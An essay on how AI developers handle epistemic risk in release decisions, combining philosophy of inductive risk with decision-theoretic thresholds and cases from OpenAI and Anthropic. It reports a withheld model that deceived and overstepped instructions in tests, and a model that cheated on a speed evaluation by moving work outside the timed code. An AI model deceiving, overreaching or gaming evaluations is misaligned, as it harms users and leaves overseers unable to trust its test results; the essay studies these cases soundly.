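# How AI developers' formal and informal decision processes shape the handling of epistemic risk

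## Epistemic risk and the decisions that carry it in AI development

AI developers decide what to train, what to test, what their own staff may use and what to release before they know how dangerous or unreliable a system is. Epistemic risk here is the risk of misjudging that danger or unreliability. How often a developer misjudges a system depends on the quality of its tests and on its decision process: who chooses the tests, who reads the results, who must approve a release, and who can persuade the approver. This matters most at frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

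OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in September 2026, after releasing a flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to launch a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, with a large gain in handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, the new model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). OpenAI dropped the release, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

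Jackson approved of the decision but objected to a private company making it, an objection that belongs to a longer argument over who may set standards of evidence. Even a plainly bad score does not settle whether to release a model. An evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, measures how often the model behaves badly in situations built by researchers, but the people deciding on a release want to know how it will behave in situations customers create. With a launch a few weeks away, somebody has to judge whether the difference from the old model is large enough to matter, and whether the testers have found a real tendency or an oddity of their set-up. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides, which reduces how much is left to judgement but does not eliminate it.

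### Being wrong and doing harm

Epistemic risk is the risk of error in producing or using knowledge, from the choice of what to measure to the final conclusion. Inductive risk, one kind of epistemic risk, is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one on incomplete evidence. *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* (Harvard and Winsberg, 2022) traces the term to a 1954 paper by the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used the example of a lump of sugar. Calling the lump soluble when nobody has put it in water is a generalization that may be wrong. "This model does not deceive its users" is the same type of claim, because it covers how the model would behave in conversations that have not happened yet.

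Both kinds of risk are distinct from the harm. Harvard and Winsberg borrow a scheme from risk analysis that separates a hazard (riding a motorcycle) from a hazardous event (crashing) and from the harm (injury or death). In a release decision, the hazard is endorsing the claim that the model is safe enough, the hazardous event is endorsing it when it is false, and the harm is what people suffer as a result. A false endorsement doesn't always lead to harm, and harm can occur without one. A developer may wrongly clear a model that could help with a cyberattack, and no attacker may ever try it. Another developer may judge correctly that a serious failure is unlikely, and the failure may still happen. A year without accidents is therefore rather weak evidence of good judgement.

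Suppose a coding assistant is due for release, but in 3 of 200 simulated jobs it deleted files it had no permission to touch. The testers suspect a fault in the simulation. If the tendency is real and the developer releases the assistant, the developer has judged a dangerous system acceptable, which is a miss. If the simulation was at fault and the developer holds the assistant back, the developer has judged an acceptable system dangerous, which is a false alarm. The observed rate is 1.5 percent, but with so few jobs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). That range applies to real jobs only if the simulated ones resemble them.

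Developers tend to discover a miss, because customers use the system and some of them complain, but they rarely discover a false alarm. Customers will never use GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, though their experience might have shown that the tests exaggerated the risk. The delay to a launch, however, is obvious immediately, whether or not the alarm was false.

### Errors that enter before any conclusion

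Running 2,000 jobs instead of 200 would narrow the range around 1.5 percent, but it wouldn't fix a bad definition of "permission". The philosophers Biddle and Kukla address roughly this kind of problem in "The Geography of Epistemic Risk", a 2017 chapter. According to *Exploring Inductive Risk*, Hicks's review of the book that contains the chapter, they wanted to reserve "inductive risk" for one specific case and held that most writers who used the term were discussing something broader. They called the broader thing "epistemic risk" and "phronetic risk". Phronetic risks arise in activities that come before empirical reasoning or form part of it, where people have to balance the possible errors in light of values and interests.

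The clearest cases come from medicine. *Infertility, epistemic risk, and disease definitions* (2017) points out that before anyone can research a condition, somebody has to identify it as a medical condition and decide how to recognize sufferers and measure progress. A 2016 paper by Justin B. Biddle, according to the abstract on his Georgia Tech page, examines the overdiagnosis that follows when doctors expand the definition of a disease, and argues that some supposed extensions of inductive risk do not fit the original argument. Overdiagnosis of this kind fits badly because a wider definition gives more people the disease, so every diagnosis may be correct and some patients will still undergo treatment that does them no good. The same can happen with "deception" in an AI model. If testers count only false statements, a model that misleads by leaving things out will pass, and its score will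 be reported correctly.

Heather Douglas, the philosopher who revived the subject in 2000, had already extended "inductive risk" to cover the choice of methods and the handling of data. Harvard and Winsberg want a separate name because they think this broader use makes "error" ambiguous. A claim can be true or false, whereas a study design can only be adequate or inadequate for some purpose. For example, a clinical trial that compares the drug adalimumab with methotrexate does not show how adalimumab compares with sulfasalazine, and checking whether the trial's findings are true would not reveal that gap. Winsberg has also imagined scientists in 1925 deciding whether to fund a study of whether smoking causes cancer, which most of them think improbable. They cannot know whether the study would raise or lower the probability, but they can be fairly sure it would change it. A developer that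 decides against testing for some behaviour is in the same position, and keeps its old estimate because it has no new evidence to change it.

The wide notion can be stretched to cover every choice that somebody later regrets. Still, the distinction is useful inside a company because the remedies differ. More data of the same sort reduces inductive risk, but fixing an inadequate definition requires someone with the standing to reopen it, possibly after months of work on tests that assume it.

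Some epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, use "epistemic risk" differently. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, find two senses of the term in that literature, and the more common one covers only the risk of forming a false belief. They explain this preference by the epistemologist's usual job, which is to examine someone else's true belief, with all the facts in hand, and ask whether it counts as knowledge. People still conducting an inquiry, as AI developers are, face other risks too, such as failing to find truths and failing to collect evidence. A company that never tested for deception and has no opinion on it holds no false belief about it, but still runs a considerable epistemic risk.

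### One system from data to release

A new general-purpose model may have a filter that screens the requests people send to it. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts each request into harmful or harmless. Philosophers have studied in some detail how classifiers are made.

Work on the filter starts with examples. A data team, often with contractors, collects and labels old requests, and so decides in effect what "harmful" means. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, stresses that such data never determine a single model. Several models can fit the same examples but disagree about new ones, and the modeller's assumptions determine which one the company gets. Training cannot correct for unrepresentative examples, because it measures error against those same examples. If nearly all the labelled weapons requests are in English, the filter may look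 excellent but let through the same requests in Turkish. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, similarly concludes that building programs to estimate whether an offender will offend again requires human decisions about trade-offs, and that those decisions reflect values. The philosopher Johnson, also writing on recidivism programs, argues that values enter through the design of the program as well as through the data and the final use.

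Next, engineers choose a metric, often the usual one. This may be accuracy, the share of cases that the classifier gets right. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 requests seek help with a weapon. A filter that blocks nothing is then 99.9 percent accurate, though it misses all 10. Karaca makes the point with cancer, where few people are sick and missing one of them does far more harm than sending a healthy person for further checks. Engineers can instead weight the two kinds of mistake differently. In Karaca's example of a bank that screens loan applicants, the ratio between the costs of refusing a reliable customer and accepting an unreliable one depends on how much financial risk the bank is willing to take, and a different ratio yields a different model from the same records.

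Suppose filter A passes 2 harmful requests and blocks 40 harmless ones, while filter B passes 8 and blocks 10. If passing a harmful request is *w* times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the total harm is 2*w* + 40 for A and 8*w* + 10 for B. B is better when *w* is below 5, and A when it is above 5. The data do not determine *w*. Karaca also observes that the people who build a model and the people who decide whether to accept it are usually different people, making different value judgements. An executive who approves a filter therefore also approves someone's choice of *w*, perhaps without knowing that a choice was made.

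Evaluation begins once the model is trained and the filter is in place. Specialist staff, sometimes with outside testers, decide which behaviours to look for, how many situations to test, and how hard to try to elicit bad behaviour. Weak attempts produce falsely reassuring scores, as do situations so artificial that the model behaves differently in them than it would anywhere else. A broken simulation can cause the opposite error by making a sound model look reckless.

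Next, the evaluation team and senior safety researchers usually condense the scores into a short summary that busy decision-makers can act on, and much depends on which comparison they choose. A finding that a model is "more prone to deception than previous models" is informative, and in OpenAI's case it was alarming, but it does not show how much deception is acceptable. A new model that matches its predecessor may still be dangerous, because the predecessor may have been dangerous too. The summary also tends to leave out doubts about method that its writers would readily mention in conversation.

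Internal deployment, the developer's use of a model in its own work, often comes before any public release. Research or engineering managers commonly make the decision and may see it as minor, since the users are colleagues who know what they are handling. The main risk is misjudging the model's access, because a model that works on the company's own code and computers can reach things that no customer would let it touch. Staff also form impressions of the model as they use it, and these influence the later debate about release. Internal use can continue even if the developer cancels the public launch.

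The release decision comes last. Senior executives usually make it, with approval bodies whose names and powers vary by company. They judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable given the benefits and the release schedule. A missed danger or a false alarm becomes final at this point, though its cause may be a labelling guide that none of these decision-makers has read.

### Written rules and personal judgement

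No executive could check all of those earlier choices and still release anything. People decide with limited information, time and ability to calculate, a condition that the economist and organizational theorist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. In his account, they look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find one. Organizations cope by dividing the work and adopting routines, so most people in them rely on conclusions they have not examined.

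According to Hicks, Biddle and Kukla objected that philosophers had treated the management of these risks as something that happens in individual researchers' minds, and had neglected the culture of research communities and the organization of institutions. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, adds another reason to look beyond the individual. People often apply a convention without reflection, or trust an instrument whose workings they cannot inspect, and the values behind the resulting judgement may then be those of an institution or of people long gone. For example, an engineer who reuses last year's pass mark also adopts the earlier judgement about which errors to tolerate.

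Judgements move through a company by formal and informal routes. The formal route is the written sequence of reports, reviews and approvals that a decision should pass through. The informal route is influence through conversation, reputation, personal trust, staff pressure or habit. Jain's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standards is compatible with either route, because a standard can be a number written down before the tests or a shared sense among researchers that a model is not good enough.

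Companies need the informal route partly because written rules cannot cover every case. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) draws on about five hours of open-ended discussions with five practitioners: three at a maker of medical devices, a cyber-security expert who worked on vehicles, and a policy expert from the British medical regulator. British rules sort medical devices into risk classes, and the sorting relies on precedent. The policy expert said that the rules hardly deal with automation. The device maker's principal data scientist said that when a product contains new AI, there may be no earlier device to compare it with and no agreed level of accuracy, so the manufacturer has to come up with its own method and hope that the regulator finds it fair. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and none of the five worked at a frontier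 developer. But these practitioners work in industries with established safety rules, and the newer frameworks for frontier AI probably have at least as many gaps.

Personal judgement can cover cases that written rules miss, but it is hard to inspect. A veteran researcher's unease about a model may come from long experience or from a quarrel with the team that built it, and colleagues cannot always tell which. A written rule at least lets an outsider check whether the company followed it and treated this release like the last one.

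An outsider can check the procedure, however, but not the understanding behind it. In Crabtree and colleagues' study, a cyber-security expert had examined a braking system with between 18 and 23 sensors, all augmented by machine learning, but the safety engineers who had to sign for the brakes said in interviews that the vehicle had no machine learning.

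## How much evidence is enough, and who sets the standard

Whoever signs for a product, with or without understanding it, accepts that the evidence of its safety is strong enough. The required strength is the standard of evidence, and decision theory offers a simple way to set one. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, L_M the loss from a miss and L_F the loss from a false alarm. Releasing the system carries an expected loss of *p* × L_M. Withholding it carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_F. Withholding is the better choice when *p* × L_M exceeds (1 − *p*) × L_F, which rearranges to

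*p* > L_F / (L_F + L_M).

Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 5. The threshold is then 5/105, or 4.8 percent. A developer should hold back even a system that is 95 percent likely to be fine, because a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

Now suppose *p* starts at 5 percent, just above the threshold, and the developer has a test that misses 20 percent of dangerous systems and flags 10 percent of acceptable ones. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 50 would be dangerous and 950 acceptable. Of the 865 that pass, 10 would be dangerous, so a pass lowers *p* to about 1.2 percent. Of the 135 that fail, 40 would be dangerous, so a fail raises *p* to about 30 percent. The developer should release after a pass and withhold after a fail, even though a system that fails is still more likely than not to be acceptable.

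Without the test, the developer's best option is to withhold, with an expected loss of 4.75. The test lowers this to about 1.5, so it is worth running if it adds less than about 3.3 in losses, including those from delay. But the test can't change the decision if the developer starts far enough from the threshold. If *p* starts above 18 percent, it stays above the 4.8 percent threshold even after a pass, and if it starts below 0.6 percent, it stays below the threshold even after a fail.

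In practice, a developer has to argue about every number in this calculation. A colleague who starts from 20 percent would put the danger at 5.3 percent after a pass, and should still object to the release. Someone who puts the harm from a miss at 1,000 has a threshold of 0.5 percent, and would object even at 1.2 percent. The test's error rates are uncertain too. To learn that a test misses 20 percent of dangerous systems, the developer needs systems it knows are dangerous. It can train flawed models on purpose and see how many the test catches, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

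The formula also assumes only two options, but developers often have a third, which is to release with stronger safeguards. If the safeguards cut the loss from a miss from 100 to 20, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and a previously unacceptable system can become acceptable without any new evidence about it. The rule therefore won't settle a dispute by itself, but people can use it to find out whether they disagree about the danger, the losses or the test, since each disagreement needs a different discussion.

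### Who should weigh the errors

The threshold depends on how bad each error would be, and it is not obvious that the people who run the tests should judge that. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they cannot avoid it. His argument, which Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, quote and then attack, runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
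2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements in their capacity as scientists. Hardly anyone disputes step 2 of his argument, and step 4 states the threshold formula in words. If Rudner is right, an evaluator who writes "this model gives no meaningful help with weapons" has already chosen a ratio between L_M and L_F. Either the executives should set that ratio beforehand, or the evaluator should be accountable for choosing it.

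Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 by rejecting step 1. In his view, experts should report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act decide whether to accept it, because one hypothesis bears on many decisions and the consequences of a mistake differ among them. This argument fits AI developers well, since the same evaluation may inform internal deployment, a limited release and a general release, and a single verdict of "safe" cannot suit all three. Under Jeffrey's division of work, the evaluator reports the 1.2 percent and the executive supplies the 4.8.

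Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that stating the probability is 1.2 percent is itself accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. That answer works for one person, but an evaluation team has to stop testing at some point and report a number.

Heather Douglas replies that values enter before anyone has a probability to report, because choices of method also carry inductive risk. The standard example is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals. Toxicologists must choose a significance level, the cut-off for treating a difference between groups as real. A lenient cut-off produces more false positives, which lead to needless regulation and costs to industry, while a strict one produces more false negatives, which harm public health. An evaluator faces the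 same choice when grading. Suppose that the coding assistant that deleted files without permission in 3 of 200 simulated jobs also did something arguably forbidden in 6 more. The rate is 1.5 percent or 4.5 percent, depending on how the grader treats the doubtful cases, and an executive who receives only one of those figures cannot undo the grader's choice. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence to demand, but not to count as reasons to believe the conclusion. A developer's executives should therefore say which error they fear more before grading starts, and its evaluators should report both figures.

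Uygun Tunç and Tunç think the whole argument fails. They say that pointing out that every threshold leaves room for error only shows that scientific knowledge is fallible, which defenders of value-free science also accept. Scientists use a significance level only to decide whether the data show a real difference, and they accept a larger claim after several different methods have supported it. In the dioxin case, they blame studies too small to show whether the chemical is harmless below some dose or carries risk at every dose. Larger samples could answer that question, they argue, whereas a value judgement only ends the discussion. They add that people have no shared way to settle disagreements over social values, so relying on values makes consensus harder and invites wishful thinking. On this view, evaluators should set their pass mark on statistical grounds before testing, check the result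 by other methods, and leave the consequences of a launch out of their assessment.

The best part of this critique is its warning about wishful thinking, given who pays the evaluators. Its weakness here is timing, because Uygun Tunç and Tunç expect rational disagreements to fade as evidence accumulates, and a launch date usually arrives before that happens. They also separate accepting a scientific claim from deciding how to act. A release is a decision about how to act, so even if they are right about science, somebody at the developer still needs a threshold. Jeffrey's division, with Douglas's correction, looks like the sensible default. Evaluators would report a probability together with the range that their debatable choices produce, and executives would write down their loss ratio before seeing those figures.

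### The burden of proof in three decisions

The formula gives an answer for every value of *p*. When people cannot agree on *p*, they need a burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. This rule can matter as much as the test. If advocates of release must show that the probability of danger is below 1 percent, a system that passes the test at 1.2 percent still cannot be released. If objectors must instead show that the system is more likely dangerous than not, it can be released even if it fails the test at 30 percent.

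Anthropic put the burden of proof on the case for release in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. The threshold in this case concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude models had kept improving in the relevant knowledge and skills. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model under the stricter protections. According to the current version of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and security controls.

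Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to every model, because no test brings *p* to zero. In practice it has to mean that *p* is above some small level, which the developer may never have written down. A low level was reasonable here because a false alarm would have had minor consequences. If Opus 4 was in fact harmless, the result was extra engineering and some refused questions about biology, and customers still got the model.

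OpenAI applied a similar rule to its upcoming model Astra on August 7, 2026. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models one level lower, at "High". A few days of testing could hardly prove or refute a claim about "many" real systems, so the decision depended mostly on where the burden of proof lay.

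The finding led OpenAI to pause internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its tighter security requirements, isolate its test environments, and set monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. GPT-6 Astra came out the following month. As with Opus 4, doubt about the model's abilities changed the conditions of its release but did not prevent it.

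GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor that OpenAI held back in September, is a different case because testers had observed bad behaviour, including poor scores on alignment tests, as Jackson notes, rather than merely lacking reassurance. Deception and overreach are also tendencies, so a threshold defined by ability does not cover them. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*), but that bar may have been written or informal. The consequence was the most severe of the three, since customers did not get the model at all. Still, a false alarm would have harmed them less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, and OpenAI had launched two further GPT-6 models the week before, as Gangwar mentions, so customers missed an improvement but kept the existing models.

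### When the tests run out

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to apply than any of these. Under its policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The substitution criterion is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The acceleration criterion is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and finds it plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.

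Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding criterion. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models advance by a factor of 9, so a year at double speed has to bring two years of progress, a factor of 81. Doubling each researcher's output may fall well short of that. The criterion also sets different standards of evidence for the doubling and its cause. Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, but the explanation for it need only be plausible. Doubt about the cause therefore counts towards crossing the threshold, but it is unclear how doubt about the speed should count.

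Ordinary tests are no longer much help. According to *Section 2*, notes on the system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, the successor to Opus 4.6, the model beat the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's suite of automated research tests. On one task it made a piece of code 399 times faster, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. It cheated in some attempts, once by moving the work outside the part of the program that the test timed, and Anthropic excluded those attempts. If every new model passes a test, whether or not the model is dangerous, a pass does not change *p*. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

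### Asking the staff

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so for its February 2026 Risk Report it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members about Claude Opus 4.6. The survey's methods are known in unusual detail because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

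Five of the 16 initially chose something higher. Anthropic contacted them, concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. Only 15 of the 16, some of them after a follow-up, had put the chance below 50 percent.

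That is a weak result even if all 15 were right, because the survey would have come out the same if every one of them had privately thought 45 percent. METR made this point about the range of answers. It makes the survey almost useless for judging a threshold like the 4.8 percent above, because "below 50 percent" includes values on both sides of that threshold. METR also noticed that the survey's opening line told respondents the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and that the table containing the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". It also doubted that a follow-up conversation was neutral. Following up only the high answers also corrects mistakes in only one direction.

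People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools and the programmers' habits have changed a great deal since then, but METR still cited its experience with such trials as a reason to distrust the survey. It eventually agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, basing this on outside evidence that included its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports that the model had automated a field of research.

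Anthropic has continued to survey its staff, and its survey for Mythos Preview had 18 respondents, one of whom dissented, according to *Section 2*. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites a March 2026 poll that asked 130 employees how much more productive AI had made them. It also cites an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, which it says almost certainly overstates the true gain. By autumn, staff were informally reporting that internal models multiplied their work about twelvefold.

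That figure may be more plausible than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Since computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra to around ten. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it assumes the very doubling that the staff's answers would ideally confirm, so its agreement with those answers is only mildly reassuring.

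The main question of the autumn became whether progress had doubled. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

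The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's fuller study drew on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. With a range that wide, the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic counts as having crossed the threshold by August if it has to show that it is below, but not if somebody else has to show that it is above.

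On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a share prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Cotra had already read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had met the threshold, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to Anthropic's conclusion about the model itself.

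The formula suggests that Anthropic should have declared the crossing earlier. Under its policy, crossing the threshold means that the company must get an outside review whenever it heavily redacts a Risk Report. A false alarm would have led to one review and perhaps some embarrassment, which is a much smaller loss than having less scrutiny just as research was speeding up. "Plausible" is therefore about the right standard for the speed as well as for the cause.

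### Judges with a stake

Jackson's complaint about OpenAI, that a private company should not make such decisions, applies to every judgement in this section. The people who set the standard work for companies that profit from release. This can distort a decision even if everyone is honest and reads the results correctly. Suppose that a developer bears the full loss from a false alarm, 5, but only a tenth of the loss from a miss, 10 out of 100, because strangers bear the rest. Its threshold for withholding a system is then 5/15, or 33 percent. A failed test raises *p* only to 30 percent, so the developer will release the system anyway.

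A better test removes much of the problem. If the test missed only 5 percent of dangerous systems and flagged only 2 percent of acceptable ones, a fail would raise *p* to 71 percent and a pass would lower it to 0.3 percent. After either result, the developer and the public would want the same decision. A stake in the outcome does the most damage where evidence is weak, as it is for automated AI research.

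The record is mixed. OpenAI gave up a launch, Anthropic took on protections that it may not have needed, and METR twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low. But Anthropic's discretionary choices before November nearly all favored a finding of low risk: the coarse answer scale, the follow-ups with only the worried respondents, the "none" that should have been 15 of 16, and a public statement firmer than the private one. Each is defensible or an easy slip, but their common direction looks like bias. The November announcement leaned the other way, though it appeared in a document for investors, some of whom may regard faster research as good news.

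Judging how often self-interest prevails would require examining the borderline models that companies released, and only the companies know which those were. Counting withheld models cannot settle the question, because a cancelled launch attracts press coverage while a release approved through lenient judgement looks like any other.

Giving the decision to outsiders changes the bias but may not remove it. An agency that is blamed for every miss but not for false alarms might act as if L_F were 0.5. Its threshold would then be 0.5 percent, and it would block the system that passed the original test at 1.2 percent. Even so, Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide this for Anthropic's own models.

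## The formal route from test results to a release decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the release decision alone or delegates it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tests, reports and recommendations that come first. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, then in its second version. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, and most of its text dated from 2023.

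Version 2 nevertheless still appears to be in force. OpenAI applied version 2's Critical threshold to Astra on September 1, and the posts from October 7 to November 9 on the company's news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, do not include a replacement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations but refers readers to version 2 for details of who decides on a release.

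### From the first test to the chief executive

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not yet dealt with. It also covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and major changes to an existing release, such as letting customers train the model further. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies.

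The model then goes through automated evaluations. Testers use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, with the highest settings and the best supporting software available, to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do. For each evaluation, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to elicit it.

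Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or recommend a "deep dive" to gather more evidence. A deep dive might involve human experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies, or tests by an outside organization. The group does not have to follow the scores, for instance if it doubts that an evaluation was sound.

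If the automated scores are all low, however, the group may stop without ordering a deep dive. Among 1,000 systems, 50 of them dangerous, the test from the previous section produces 10 misses and 95 false alarms. Suppose a deep dive wrongly clears 10 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly rejects 10 percent of acceptable ones. If only flagged systems get a deep dive, the false alarms fall from 95 to about 10, but the misses rise from 10 to 14. Deep dives can reduce misses only if the group also orders them for some models that passed, which the group is free to do.

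Our model has crossed the High threshold for cybersecurity, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, and gives evidence of how well the safeguards work. The report also estimates the remaining risk and states the limits of the information. OpenAI considers harm caused by malicious users separately from harm that a misaligned model causes on its own initiative. Deception like GPT-6.1 Astra's can affect the formal decision here, because staff can argue that a model is safe by showing that it rarely deceives anyone, and bad results on deception tests would undermine that argument.

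The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes others. To recommend release, it must be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. The objection seems right, because two advisers could agree that a 2 percent risk remains and still disagree about whether the risk has been sufficiently minimized, and the text gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

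The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

### The powers around the decision

OpenAI Leadership also appoints the advisers and their chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group. Version 2 explicitly states that the advisers have no ability to "filibuster", so they cannot block a release by withholding or delaying their recommendation.

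The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. But the board doesn't have to approve a release in advance, and a reversal afterwards may come too late. OpenAI gives an ability its own thresholds only if, among other criteria, the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and withdrawing a released model helps least against such harms.

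OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that the Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, and the company publishes its reasoning for major releases. These records would not necessarily show that leadership had overruled its advisers, or why.

Version 2 also doesn't specify which team is responsible for the Capabilities Report, so it is unclear who gathers the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Whichever account is correct, OpenAI could reorganize or shrink the group that runs the tests without changing the approval procedure. Leadership makes the release decision and is also responsible for resourcing the framework, so it influences how much evidence there will be.

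Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the update was still unfinished. The August restrictions had paused much of the work on Astra, but some training and testing continued.

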